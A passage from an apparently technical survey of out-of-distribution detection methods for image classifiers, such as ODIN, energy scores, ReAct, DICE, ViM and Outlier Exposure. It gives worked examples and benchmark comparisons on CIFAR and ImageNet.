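MSP ranks the second image as more familiar than the first, while ODIN ranks them the other way round. Liang and colleagues observed a similar pattern in real images. When they gave a CIFAR-10 network a picture of a dog, the logit for cat was close to the logit for dog, but the logit for truck was far below both. For an OOD image, the logits other than the largest were close together. MSP gives a lower score to a dog that looks a little like a cat, even though the low truck logit is strong evidence that the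 image doesn't show a truck.

The high-temperature probabilities are all close to 1/C and are not useful for estimating how likely the classifier is to be right. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) distinguishes this use of temperature from confidence calibration, which uses a much lower temperature. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, raising T above about 100 made little further difference, as expected from the formula.

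ODIN's other change is to alter the image slightly before scoring it:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log p_max(x; T))

Each pixel value moves by ε in the direction that raises the top probability. To a first approximation, log p_max increases by ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient. Suppose an ID image and an OOD image both start with a top probability of 70%, and this sum is 200 for the ID image and 50 for the OOD image. With ε = 0.001, the ID image's probability rises to about 86% and the OOD image's to about 74%. Liang and colleagues found that ID images tended to have larger gradients, even among images with the same initial score.

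Together, the changes greatly reduced FPR95 with a DenseNet, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of earlier layers. TinyImageNet here consists of small crops of ImageNet pictures. For the last row, Liang and colleagues trained the network on 80 of CIFAR-100's classes and used the other 20 as OOD data.

| ID data | OOD data | MSP FPR95 | ODIN FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 34.7% | 4.3% |
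| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (cropped scenes) | 39.3% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 95.4% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% |
| 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% |

Temperature alone produced the improvement for the cropped scenes, where ε was 0. For Gaussian noise on CIFAR-100, T was 1, so all of the improvement came from changing the image.

Neither change helped much with the held-out classes. For example, a red pepper produced logits much like an apple's, with several classes near the highest value in both cases. A detector that uses only logits can't separate two images with the same logits.

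The ID images that ODIN wrongly rejects also tend to be ones on which the classifier is less reliable, like the input halfway between the classes in the earlier two-feature example. When Liang and colleagues set the threshold to accept 80% of CIFAR-10 test images, the network correctly classified about 98.5% of the accepted images but only 82% of the rejected ones.

### Energy, and whether it measures density

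Liu and co-authors proposed a score that keeps the overall level of the logits in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020). The energy of an input is E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k), and the detector uses its negative, so that a higher score means a more familiar input:

s(x) = log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Logits of 5, 3 and 1 give an energy score of 5.14, while logits of 1, −1 and −3 give 1.14. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 86.7% for both inputs. The two scores are related by s(x) = z_max − log p_max, where z_max is the largest logit and p_max is the MSP, so for a confident prediction the energy score is almost the same as the largest logit.

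*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* argues that ordinary classifier training lowers the energy of ID data. We can see why by supposing that a training step could change the logits directly. A step of size η raises the correct class's logit by η(1 − p_y) and lowers every other logit by ηp_k. For a small η, the energy score then changes by approximately

η(p_y − Σ_k p_k²)

This can't be negative if the network already gives the correct class y the largest probability. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the score rises by 0.16η if the first class is correct, but it falls by 0.34η if the second is. Training therefore tends to raise the scores of images that the network classifies correctly. A real training step changes shared weights, so it can also raise the scores of OOD images, and ordinary training has no term to prevent this.

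Some researchers also interpret the energy score as a measure of density. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) writes

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1, and describes the score as provably aligned with the density of inputs. If this p(x) were the true ID density, energy would be a regularity-based score that needed no fitting stage.

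The density that the formula defines from the logits need not match the density of the data. Suppose we add the same quantity g(x) to every logit. The class probabilities don't change, so the training loss doesn't either, but the energy score changes by g(x). Since g can be any function of the input, classifiers with identical predictions and losses can imply very different densities.

In the two-feature example, the missing quantity is easy to identify. The logits are 1.5·x1 and −1.5·x1, and the true log density is

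log p_ID(x) = s(x) − ½(x1² + x2²) + constant

If we subtracted ½(x1² + x2²) from both logits, the energy score would rank inputs exactly by density, but classifier training doesn't favour those logits over the original ones. With the original logits, the score is about 2.26 at both (1.5, 0) and (1.5, 6), although the density is far lower at the second point. They also don't define a density over the whole plane, because exp(s(x)) grows without limit and no finite Z can normalise it. Z can be finite for images, whose pixel values have a limited range, but the objection about g(x) still applies.

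Liu and co-authors also fine-tune the classifier to give ID images low energy and auxiliary outliers high energy. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves what the best possible result of this fine-tuning would be. If m_in and m_out are the target energies for the two groups, and q(x) is the probability that a training input x came from the ID group, then

E(x) = m_out − q(x) · (m_out − m_in)

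With energy targets of −20 and −5, an input equally likely to come from the ID data or the chosen outliers should have an energy of −12.5. The fine-tuned score is therefore equivalent to a classifier that separates the two groups. It depends on the density of the ID data relative to the outliers, so changing the outliers can change how inputs are ranked.

### The size and pattern of gradients

GradNorm measures how strongly an input would change the network's weights under a particular loss. As Seleznova and colleagues describe it, the loss uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the network's output is from a uniform distribution, and the score is the sum of the absolute values of the loss's gradient.

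For the last layer, we can write the score in a simpler form. If the divergence is taken from the uniform distribution to the output, the gradient for class k's weights is (p_k − 1/C)h, so

s(x) = (Σ_i |h_i|) · (Σ_k |p_k − 1/C|)

The first factor in GradNorm's score measures the total size of the features, and the second is large when the network is confident. GradNorm should therefore flag inputs that produce weak features or nearly equal class probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already tested the divergence from a uniform distribution as a score and found that its results were close to those of MSP, which suggests that feature size is GradNorm's main addition.

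The formula also shows how the choice of loss can produce the opposite gradient findings mentioned earlier. If the loss is instead the usual cross-entropy, with the network's own prediction as the correct answer, the second factor becomes 2(1 − p_max). Suppose a two-class network has confidences of 99% and 60% for two inputs with equally large features. The factor is 0.98 for the first input and 0.2 for the second under GradNorm's loss, but 0.02 and 0.8 under cross-entropy, so the second input now has the larger gradient.

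GAIA uses gradients with respect to the input and looks at their pattern as well as their size. They form an attribution map, which estimates how much each part of the image contributed to the prediction. A simple version, called a saliency map, gives pixel i the value

A_i = |∂z_c / ∂x_i|

where c is the predicted class. Integrated gradients, another version, starts from a baseline image b, such as a black one. It averages the gradient along the straight line from b to x and multiplies the result by x_i − b_i. This accounts for the whole change in the logit between the two images, whereas a saliency map describes only very small changes around x.

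GAIA assumes that these maps are disrupted when the network has no proper basis for its prediction, but a familiar and an unfamiliar input can have the same map. In the two-feature example, the first logit has a gradient of (1.5, 0) everywhere, so the points (1.5, 0) and (1.5, 6) have the same saliency map. With a baseline of (0, 0), they also have the same integrated gradients.

### Changing activations before scoring

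ReAct and DICE change the network's last step before applying a score such as energy. ReAct limits each penultimate-layer feature to a maximum c:

h̄_i = min(h_i, c)

It then computes the logits from the clipped features. The assumption is that OOD inputs sometimes produce a few very large activations, which raise a class's logit even though most of that class's features are weak.

Suppose a class has a weight of 1 for each of four features. An ID image has features 1, 1, 1 and 1, so its logit is 4. An OOD image has features 0.2, 0.3, 6 and 0.1, so its logit is 6.6. Clipping each feature at c = 2 leaves the ID image's logit at 4 but lowers the OOD image's to 2.6, so the ID image now scores higher, as it should. A c below 1 would also reduce useful activations on the ID image, so choosing c requires knowing how large activations on ID images normally are.

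DICE removes connections in the last layer instead. In the original method, by Sun and Li (2022), the contribution of feature i to class k is the weight multiplied by the feature's average over ID data:

v_ki = w_ki · average(h_i)

DICE keeps the connections with the largest contributions and sets the other weights to zero, so an OOD input can no longer raise a logit through many features that rarely matter for ID images. A connection's contribution depends on the feature's average value as well as the weight, so DICE can keep a smaller weight and remove a larger one. For example, a weight of 2 on a feature that averages 0.1 contributes 0.2, while a weight of 0.5 on a feature that averages 3 contributes 1.5, so DICE would keep the second connection over the first.

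In *Gradient Short-Circuit*, Gu, Qiao and Li choose which features to suppress separately for each input. They compute the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to the features, zero out the 5% of features with the largest gradients, and then apply the energy score. They report that gradient directions are fairly consistent around an ID image but conflict around an OOD image.

That explanation doesn't fully fit the method's default version, which uses the penultimate layer. If these features feed directly into the last layer, the gradient of z_c with respect to h is the weight vector w_c. This gradient is the same for every input the network assigns to class c, so it can't be more erratic for OOD inputs. In that case, the method removes the features with the largest weights for the predicted class and needs no backward pass.

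Gu and colleagues compared several of these methods on a DenseNet, averaging over six OOD datasets:

| Detector | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.7% | 80.1% |
| ODIN | 24.6% | 58.1% |
| Energy | 26.6% | 68.5% |
| ReAct | 26.5% | 62.3% |
| DICE | 20.8% | 49.7% |
| Gradient Short-Circuit | 7.9% | 23.2% |

Clipping made almost no difference to energy on CIFAR-10 and only a modest difference on CIFAR-100. The best result belongs to the paper's own method, so independent tests would be valuable. DICE and Gradient Short-Circuit both improved on energy, but by nearly opposite means. DICE keeps the connections that contribute most on ID data, while Gradient Short-Circuit removes the features that most influence the prediction. A method's better detection is therefore only weak evidence that the explanation given for it is correct.

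### When an unfamiliar input gets a strong response

The main objection to confidence-based detection is that a ReLU network's confidence can approach 100% as an input moves farther from the training data, as Hein and colleagues showed in the result described earlier. The two-feature example shows how this also affects other scores. Higher values mean a more familiar input in every column except the last.

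| Input | Top probability | Energy score | GradNorm, last layer | Squared distance to nearest mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0) | 0.989 | 2.26 | 1.5 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 2.25 |
| (1.5, 6) | 0.989 | 2.26 | 7.3 | 36 |
| (15, 0) | almost 1 | 22.5 | 15 | 182 |

The input (15, 0) is far outside the ID region, but it ranks as more familiar than an input at a class mean under all of the first three scores. Under GradNorm, (1.5, 6) also ranks as more familiar than (1.5, 0). Unlike confidence and energy, GradNorm depends on the second feature, but it changes in the wrong direction because a larger feature makes the gradient larger.

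ReAct only partly solves this problem. In the example, clipping the first feature at its 90th percentile, about 2.34, reduces the energy score of (15, 0) from 22.5 to about 3.5. That is still higher than the scores of 80% of ID inputs, so the detector accepts the input as ID. Clipping limits how much a large activation can raise the score, but it doesn't count the excess as evidence that the input is unfamiliar.

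The theorem applies less directly to energy, because confidence depends only on the gaps between logits, while energy also depends on their level. If all the logits fall as an input moves away from the training data, but the largest falls more slowly than the others, confidence rises while the energy score falls, and an energy detector can flag the input. Whether this happens depends on the direction in which the input moves.

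The problem can also occur when pixel values stay within the fixed range used for real images. In tests by Liang and colleagues, MSP had an FPR95 of 95.4% on Gaussian noise with the CIFAR-100 DenseNet and 99.2% with another network. The DenseNet's AUROC was still 81.8%, because most ID images had even higher confidence than the noise. After tuning on other noise images, ODIN reduced these FPR95 values to 0.2% and 1.0%.

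In 2022, Dietterich and Guyer proposed a broader account, the familiarity hypothesis, which says that logit-based scores work because OOD images lack features the network has learned to recognise, rather than because the scores detect anything new in the image. For example, a CIFAR-10 network can give an image of an apple a low score without needing a feature for apples, if the image activates few of the features the network uses for its own classes.

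The measurements by Liang and colleagues fit this hypothesis. ID images had larger gaps between the top logit and the others, and the scores barely separated known classes from held-out classes that share features with them, as with the red pepper and the apple. The hypothesis also explains why such a detector may flag a plain black image that the Mahalanobis detector accepts. If all the features are zero, each logit equals the constant b_k, so the energy score is low when those constants are small.

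The hypothesis predicts that the detector will miss an unfamiliar object beside a familiar one if the unfamiliar object activates none of the features that the last layer uses. Suppose a photograph shows a bird beside an apple, and the apple activates none of these features. The bird's features are all present, so the logits are the same as without the apple, and the detector accepts the photograph. This may be harmless if the task is to classify the bird, but it is a serious failure if the detector is meant to notice unfamiliar objects, such as something unexpected on a road.

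Missing features can't be the whole explanation, though. ReAct addresses OOD images that activate some features too strongly, and its improvement over energy on CIFAR-100 suggests that such images occur. A score based on the strength of the network's response can miss these images because the response is strong.

### What "no training stage" leaves out

These detectors still need a trained classifier and a threshold. "Training-free" usually means only that a detector has no fitting stage, and someone may still have to choose its settings.

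In the original ODIN experiments, all of the detector's weights came from the classifier, but Liang and colleagues used OOD images to choose T and ε. For each OOD dataset, they set aside 1,000 images and tried ten values of T and 21 values of ε on them. They kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 and tested it on the remaining images from the same dataset.

Liang and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that the choice of tuning images appears to be unimportant. They tuned ODIN on one OOD dataset and tested it on another. With the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, ODIN's FPR95 on resized TinyImageNet images was 7.5% after tuning on the same kind of image, on scenes from iSUN or on Gaussian noise, but 14.9% after tuning on cropped LSUN scenes. Both rates are far below MSP's 40.7%. An operator may be able to tune ODIN with artificial noise, but shouldn't expect the best published result.

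*Generalized ODIN* (2020) criticised the original procedure for producing a separate ε for each OOD dataset in the benchmark. In use, an operator doesn't know which dataset the next unfamiliar input will resemble, so *Generalized ODIN* searches for ε without OOD data. It also replaces the fixed temperature with a function that the network learns. These changes remove the need for OOD examples, but they mean that an operator can't simply add the complete method to an existing classifier.

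ReAct has a fitting stage because it sets its clipping level from ID activations. In their comparison of running times, Seleznova and colleagues list ReAct as requiring training, along with Mahalanobis, KNN and GradPCA. They used the full training set on CIFAR and 50,000 images on ImageNet. ReAct's clipping level is a single number, so it is far smaller than the covariance matrix that a Mahalanobis detector needs.

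They don't mark DICE as requiring training, and they describe it as removing low-magnitude weights, which would need no data. The original DICE does need ID data, because it ranks connections by their average contribution on that data. It selects individual connections, so its selection also depends on the particular network. If retraining swaps two features, as in the earlier example, ReAct's clipping level still works, but DICE's list of connections no longer refers to the right weights.

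A detector can use ID data without being regularity-based. ReAct and DICE, for example, both take information from ID activations, but their final scores measure the strength of the network's output rather than the input's distance from ID data. The boundary is not always obvious, and Gu and colleagues list DICE among density-based methods.

Methods with default settings can also need data to check that those settings suit the network. Seleznova and colleagues used the same settings for each baseline on every benchmark. For DICE, they removed 70% of the last-layer weights, the proportion that earlier work had found best for ImageNet. DICE had the highest AUROC of any method on the ImageNet network without additional pretraining, 91.7%, but only about 35% on a pretrained CIFAR-10 network. ReAct's standard setting gave an AUROC of 21.0% on one CIFAR-100 network. Reversing the score would have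 improved the ranking, but the operator would need OOD examples to discover this.

The table summarises what each method needs, apart from the trained classifier and the ID images for setting a threshold.

| Method | ID data needed before scoring | Other data or choices |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | None | None |
| Energy | None | Temperature, usually 1 |
| Energy with fine-tuning | Labelled ID images, to retrain the network | Auxiliary outliers and two target energies |
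| ODIN, original | None for fitting; ID images for tuning | OOD images to choose T and ε |
| Generalized ODIN | Labelled ID images, to train the network | No OOD data to choose ε |
| GradNorm | None | Which weights to include |
| GAIA | None | Which attribution method to use |
| ReAct | Unlabelled ID images, for the clipping level | How much to clip |
| DICE | Unlabelled ID images, for average contributions | Share of connections to remove |
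| Gradient Short-Circuit | None | Share of features to remove, 5% by default |

### Free of fitting does not mean fast

A detector without a fitting stage can still be slow to score images. Seleznova and colleagues timed several detectors on an RTX A6000 graphics card in batches of 128 images, including image loading time. They used a ResNetV2-50 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNetV2-101 for ImageNet.

| Detector | Uses ID data for fitting? | CIFAR-10, images per second | ImageNet, images per second |
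|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | No | 2,831 | 459 |
| Energy | No | 2,815 | 458 |
| DICE | Yes, in its original form | 2,815 | 457 |
| ReAct | Yes | 2,809 | 459 |
| GradPCA | Yes | 2,654 | 103 |
| Mahalanobis | Yes | 2,538 | 363 |
| KNN | Yes | 449 | 88 |
| GAIA-Z | No | 317 | 309 |
| GAIA-A | No | 139 | 303 |

On CIFAR-10, MSP took about 0.35 milliseconds per image, while GAIA-A, one of two versions of GAIA, took 7.2. Mahalanobis was only about 10% slower than MSP, because most of its computation happens during fitting, and scoring an image takes little more than matrix multiplication. KNN was slower because it compares each image with thousands of stored ones.

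A detector can use gradients and still be fast. GradPCA was almost as fast as MSP on CIFAR-10, where it needs gradients for only the last layer. On ImageNet the last layer is much larger, and GradPCA ran at less than a quarter of MSP's speed. GAIA-A was faster on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 despite the larger network, so its times may reflect the implementation more than the method.

ODIN ran at 2,817 images per second on CIFAR-10, surprisingly close to MSP's speed. Gu and colleagues point out that ODIN has to compute the gradient for the input and then run the network again on the altered image. Seleznova and colleagues mention only a temperature of 1,000 among ODIN's settings, so they probably tested it without altering the image. Its results on CIFAR-100 were also almost identical to those of the largest logit, as expected from temperature alone when the average logit varies little between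 images. The complete ODIN should take considerably longer.

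## Where do hybrid methods sit between the two?

Hybrid detectors use both a model of ID data and a signal that the network is behaving abnormally. Some combine the two in the final score, which leaves the classifier unchanged and requires only a fitting stage. Others use a model of ID data to change how the classifier trains, or apply one family's score to a quantity the other family computes. Where a hybrid combines the two approaches largely determines what training it needs and which inputs it still misses.

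### An extra class for unfamiliar inputs

As earlier examples showed, two inputs can have the same logits but very different features. Distance from the ID subspace captures that difference but ignores which class an input resembles. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine the two by giving the classifier one more class, whose logit grows with the distance. Their method, virtual-logit matching, works as follows:

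1. Shift the features so that the logits need no constants b_k.
2. Find the D directions with the largest eigenvalues in the shifted features of ID images. The residual r(x) is the length of the part of an input's features that lies outside these directions.
3. Compute a scale factor α, the average largest logit on ID images divided by their average residual.
4. Score an input by the softmax probability of the extra class, whose logit is α r(x):

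ViM(x) = exp(α r(x)) / (exp(α r(x)) + Σ_k exp(z_k))

A higher score means a less familiar input. Without α, the residual might be too small relative to the logits to affect the score, or large enough to drown them out. Wang and colleagues estimate the directions and α from 200,000 ImageNet training images, without using labels. They keep 1,000 directions for networks with more than 1,500 features and 512 for the rest.

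Ranking inputs by ViM is the same as ranking them by

α r(x) − log Σ_k exp(z_k)

which is the scaled residual minus the energy score. ViM is therefore a regularity-based score and an abnormality-based one in a fixed proportion.

In the earlier two-feature example, the ID data vary most along x1, so with D = 1 the residual is |x2|. The largest logit averages 2.34 and the residual averages 0.80, so α is about 2.34/0.80, or 2.93. A threshold of about 0.98 flags 5% of ID inputs.

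| Input (x1, x2) | Residual | Energy score | Probability of the extra class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0) | 0 | 2.26 | 0.09 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| (1.5, 1) | 1 | 2.26 | 0.66 |
| (1.5, 6) | 6 | 2.26 | almost 1 |
| (15, 6) | 6 | 22.5 | 0.007 |

ViM gives the same results as the distance detector on the two inputs where the families differed. It accepts (0, 0), halfway between the classes, and flags (1.5, 6). It also ranks (0, 0) as more familiar than (1.5, 1), an ordinary ID input. If every OOD input fell at (0, 0), energy alone would have an AUROC of 100% and ViM about 41%, because the ID inputs' residuals outweigh the difference in energy.

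The last row shows the opposite failure. The residual alone would flag (15, 6), but the energy score is high enough to cancel the residual, so ViM rates the input as more familiar than a class mean.

### What the combination gains and loses

Wang and colleagues found that the combination beat both of its parts on real images. The table gives AUROCs for a convolutional network trained only on ImageNet. OpenImage-O is their own set of 17,632 individually checked photographs, and ImageNet-O contains images selected to fool detectors.

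| OOD data | Energy | Residual | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 84.8% | 80.6% | 91.5% |
| Textures | 81.1% | 97.7% | 98.9% |
| iNaturalist | 84.5% | 76.8% | 89.3% |
| ImageNet-O | 63.6% | 81.6% | 83.9% |
| Average | 78.5% | 84.1% | 90.9% |

The gain was largest where neither part clearly outperformed the other. On a vision transformer pretrained on a larger dataset, the averages were already high, at 92.9% for the residual and 94.9% for energy, which left less room for improvement. ViM averaged 96.2%. Wang and colleagues also tried multiplying α by various factors, but no other value did better overall. They found it easy to tune α for one kind of OOD data but hard to improve the results on all four sets at once.

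On iNaturalist, ReAct and one other detector did better than ViM. The iNaturalist images had the smallest average residual of the four sets, 4.65 compared with 8.16 for Textures, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the residual contributed little there.

If that explanation is right, near-OOD images should cause trouble. *GROOD* (ElAraby, Sahoo and colleagues, 2023) lists results from the OpenOOD benchmark that support this. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

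| ID data | Energy, near-OOD | ViM, near-OOD | Energy, far-OOD | ViM, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.6% | 88.7% | 91.2% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.9% | 75.0% | 79.8% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet-200 | 82.5% | 78.7% | 90.9% | 91.3% |
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 72.1% | 89.5% | 92.7% |

Adding the residual to energy improved far-OOD detection on all four datasets but worsened near-OOD detection on three of them by about four to six points. The input at (0, 0) suggests that near-OOD detection gets worse when near-OOD features stay close to the ID subspace, because their residuals then look like those of ID images and the residual term mostly adds noise to a useful energy score. Since α gives the two terms roughly equal weight for every input, ViM cannot reduce the residual's weight when it is uninformative.

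### Other ways to combine scores

Guan and co-authors (2023) multiply instead of subtracting. They first had to correct the PCA reconstruction error, which separates ID from OOD features poorly by itself. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) explains that the error depends on both the features' angle to the ID subspace and their length, which is typically larger for ID inputs.

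Suppose the features have mean 0. An ID image has features of length 20, and 30% of that length lies outside the subspace, so its error is 6. An OOD image has features of length 10, with 50% outside, so its error is only 5 and it looks more familiar. Dividing each error by the length of the features gives 0.3 and 0.5, which puts the two in the right order. As *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* sets out the full score, it multiplies this corrected error by energy:

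s(x) = (1 − e(x)/‖h‖) · log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Multiplication works only when the energy score is positive. If an input's energy score were −2.6, a larger reconstruction error would bring the product closer to zero and make the input look more familiar. This cannot happen if the largest logit is positive.

Seleznova and colleagues compared Guan and co-authors' detector with energy on two CIFAR-100 networks and two ImageNet networks. Guan and co-authors' detector had the higher average AUROC on all four, by 1.3 to 7.3 points. However, CoRP, the kernel PCA detector described earlier, beat it on three of the four without using the logits. A better description of the ID region can therefore improve detection more than adding a second signal. The two improvements can also be combined, since *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports even better results when its reconstruction error is combined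 with existing scores.

COOD learns how to combine several scores, so nobody has to choose the formula. To learn this, it needs inputs on which the scores disagree, which normally means both ID and OOD examples. A fixed formula like ViM's has no such requirement, but it uses the same weights everywhere.

*PROTON* (2026), a method for medical images, needs no ID images even for fitting. It starts from the MCM score, which compares an image with the class names, and adds the distance to prototypes it builds from incoming test images. It relies on MCM alone until enough images have arrived. The same image can therefore receive different scores early and late in the stream, and a run of OOD images could distort the prototypes, just as contaminated fitting data distorts a class mean.

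### Networks that output distances

Other hybrids change the classifier itself. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), by van Amersfoort and co-authors, introduced deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which replaces the softmax layer with distances to class centroids. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) gives the output for class c as

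K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

where f(x) is the feature vector, W_c a learned matrix, e_c the centroid of the class, n the number of dimensions of the centroid and σ a constant. The network predicts the class with the largest K_c, and the detector uses that same value as its score. The centroids are running averages that the network updates as it trains, so DUQ has no separate fitting stage.

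DUQ measures confidence by how close an input is to a class centroid, and its outputs don't have to sum to 1 as softmax probabilities do. In a model with three centroids, an input far from all of them might get outputs of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and the detector can flag it because even the largest is small. If we rescaled these outputs to sum to 1, the largest would become 0.5 and would no longer show that the input is far from every centroid.

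This is useful only if different images have different features, which ordinary training doesn't ensure. Van Amersfoort and co-authors therefore add a gradient penalty, which discourages the outputs from changing too much or too little when the input changes. But the penalty applies only to the gradient's overall length, so in the two-feature example, a network could satisfy it by responding strongly to x1 and ignoring x2. It would then still miss (1.5, 6).

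The penalty also made training difficult. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a ResNet-50. The paper attributes this to the gradient penalty and replaces it with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. After careful tuning, the modified method trained, but less stably than its competitors.

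One of those competitors, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), trains a network with spectral normalisation and then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. *probly* (2026) describes DDU as using feature density to judge whether an input is unfamiliar, and the entropy of the softmax output, which measures how evenly it spreads probability, to judge whether the input is ambiguous. By these criteria, (1.5, 6) is unfamiliar and (0, 0) is ambiguous. DDU takes one signal from each family and keeps them separate, so neither can cancel the other the way energy cancelled the residual at (15, 6). An operator who must accept or reject each input still has to decide what to do with ambiguous ones.

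### Teaching the network to behave abnormally

Ordinary abnormality-based detectors rely on OOD inputs happening to produce unusual outputs. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) trains the network to produce them. It adds a term to the training loss for a set of auxiliary outliers, which for a classifier is

L_OE(x) = −(1/C) Σ_k log p_k(x)

With C classes, this loss is smallest when every class gets a probability of 1/C. For the apple photograph from earlier, with probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, the loss is 2.14, while three equal probabilities would reduce it to 1.10. The network learns to spread its probabilities more evenly on the outliers, in the hope that it will do the same on other OOD inputs. The paper reports that what the network learns carries over to kinds of outlier it hasn't been trained on.

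*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* points out that fine-tuning with energy doesn't force the network to give outliers equal class probabilities. The loss for an outlier falls to zero once its energy passes the target, so training doesn't push the energy further. On CIFAR-10, *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* reports that fine-tuning cut the energy score's average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 33.0% to 3.3%.

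Outlier Exposure uses outliers but doesn't model the region that ID data occupy, so it is an abnormality-based method. It becomes part of a hybrid when a method adds a model of that region and uses it to determine either where the outliers come from or where their features should lie.

*VOS* (2022), by Du and co-authors, uses a model of ID data to make the outliers. During training, it estimates the distribution of features in each class, samples artificial feature vectors from regions where that distribution's density is low, and trains the network to give these "virtual outliers" a different uncertainty from ID data. This removes the need to collect outlier images and check that none of them show ID classes. In the two-feature example, the samples would include points such as (1.5, 3), which would push the network to respond to x2. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025),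 which includes the work as a chapter, reports that VOS lowered FPR95 by up to 9.36 points compared with the previous best method for object detectors, which locate and name objects in an image.

However, virtual outliers are feature vectors, so training on them can help the network detect only images whose features fall outside the in-distribution region. If the network maps an image of an apple to the features of a typical bird, no virtual outlier sampled from a low-density region will resemble it.

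### Moving OOD features out of the ID subspace

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use real outliers and choose where their features should go. Since neural collapse lines up ID features with the C weight vectors, the other dimensions are almost empty, and the method pushes outliers into them with a separation loss, where z is the outlier's feature vector and w_k the weight vector of class k, both scaled to length 1:

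L_Sep = (1/C) Σ_k |z · w_k|

A cluster loss, −z · w_y, pulls each ID image towards the weight vector of its own class y. The network first trains normally so that its features can collapse, then continues training with both losses and Outlier Exposure. Anyone who already has a well-trained classifier can skip the first stage.

The separation loss and Outlier Exposure are closely related. If an outlier's features are perpendicular to every weight vector, its logits equal the constants b_k, and when these are similar, the class probabilities are nearly equal, which is the goal of Outlier Exposure. But Outlier Exposure can also make the probabilities nearly equal by shrinking the features towards zero without changing their direction. Shrinking doesn't reduce the separation loss, because that loss doesn't depend on the features' length. This difference is consistent with a plot by Wu and colleagues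 of features from a network trained with Outlier Exposure, where unseen OOD images still lay in nearly the same subspace as ID images.

They then tested which losses mattered, using 300,000 outlier images in training and five other OOD datasets for the test:

| Losses added to ordinary training | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 3.4% | 37.8% |
| Outlier Exposure and cluster | 3.6% | 39.9% |
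| Outlier Exposure and separation | 2.7% | 33.3% |
| All three | 2.5% | 29.5% |

Tightening the in-distribution region without moving the outliers away from it made detection slightly worse. Detection also depended on how the outliers were separated from that region. When Wu and colleagues replaced both feature losses with versions based on Euclidean distance, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 43.2%, worse than with Outlier Exposure alone.

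Most of the improvement still came from using outliers. Without them, MSP had an FPR95 of 79.1% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the two feature losses lowered Outlier Exposure's FPR95 only from 59.7% to 56.7% with a ResNet-50, and from 57.5% to 56.9% with a vision transformer.

The final score adds a feature term to confidence:

s(x) = max_k p_k + (1/C) Σ_k |z · w_k|

The feature term in this score is tiny, so the mixture is less even than it looks. In a fully collapsed network, an ID image's features have a cosine of 1 with their own class and −1/(C − 1) with each of the others, so the average absolute cosine is 2/C. With 100 classes that is 0.02, while confidence can vary from 0.01 to 1. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that the combined score is only slightly better than MSP on the same network. Their method uses the ID subspace mainly in training, and at test time it is close to a confidence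 detector.

### Gradients with a borrowed score

*Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, describes a method that models ID data and then computes a confidence score. The method computes the gradient of an input's energy with respect to the network's weights and projects it onto a small set of directions, either the principal components of ID gradients or, to save time, the mean gradient of each class. An additional linear network converts the projected gradient into logits, which are scored with MSP or energy.

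The projection here discards the part of each gradient that lies outside the subspace before any scoring begins, whereas GradPCA uses that part in its score. In the earlier example with three weights, one centred gradient was (0.5, 0.2, 1) and the only direction was (1, −1, 0)/√2. Ignoring the scaling of individual weights, the projection reduces this gradient to a single number, 0.21, and would give the same number for (0.5, 0.2, 0). GradPCA gives these gradients different scores, 0.19 and 0.39, because they differ in how much lies outside the subspace.

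On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found that the component of a test gradient outside the ten class-mean directions was on average 68% as long as the whole gradient. When they used 200 principal components instead, the component left out averaged 8%. These gradients come from a different function than GradPCA's, but the figures are still a reason to be cautious about the claim that ID gradients need only one dimension per class.

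With an ImageNet ResNet-50, replacing features with projected gradients raised the AUROC of energy from 87.1% to 93.1% and that of KNN from 85.3% to 88.1%, but lowered that of Mahalanobis from 64.1% to 49.3%, which is close to chance. An ensemble using both features and gradients reached 96.1%, compared with 95.5% for the best single score on gradients.

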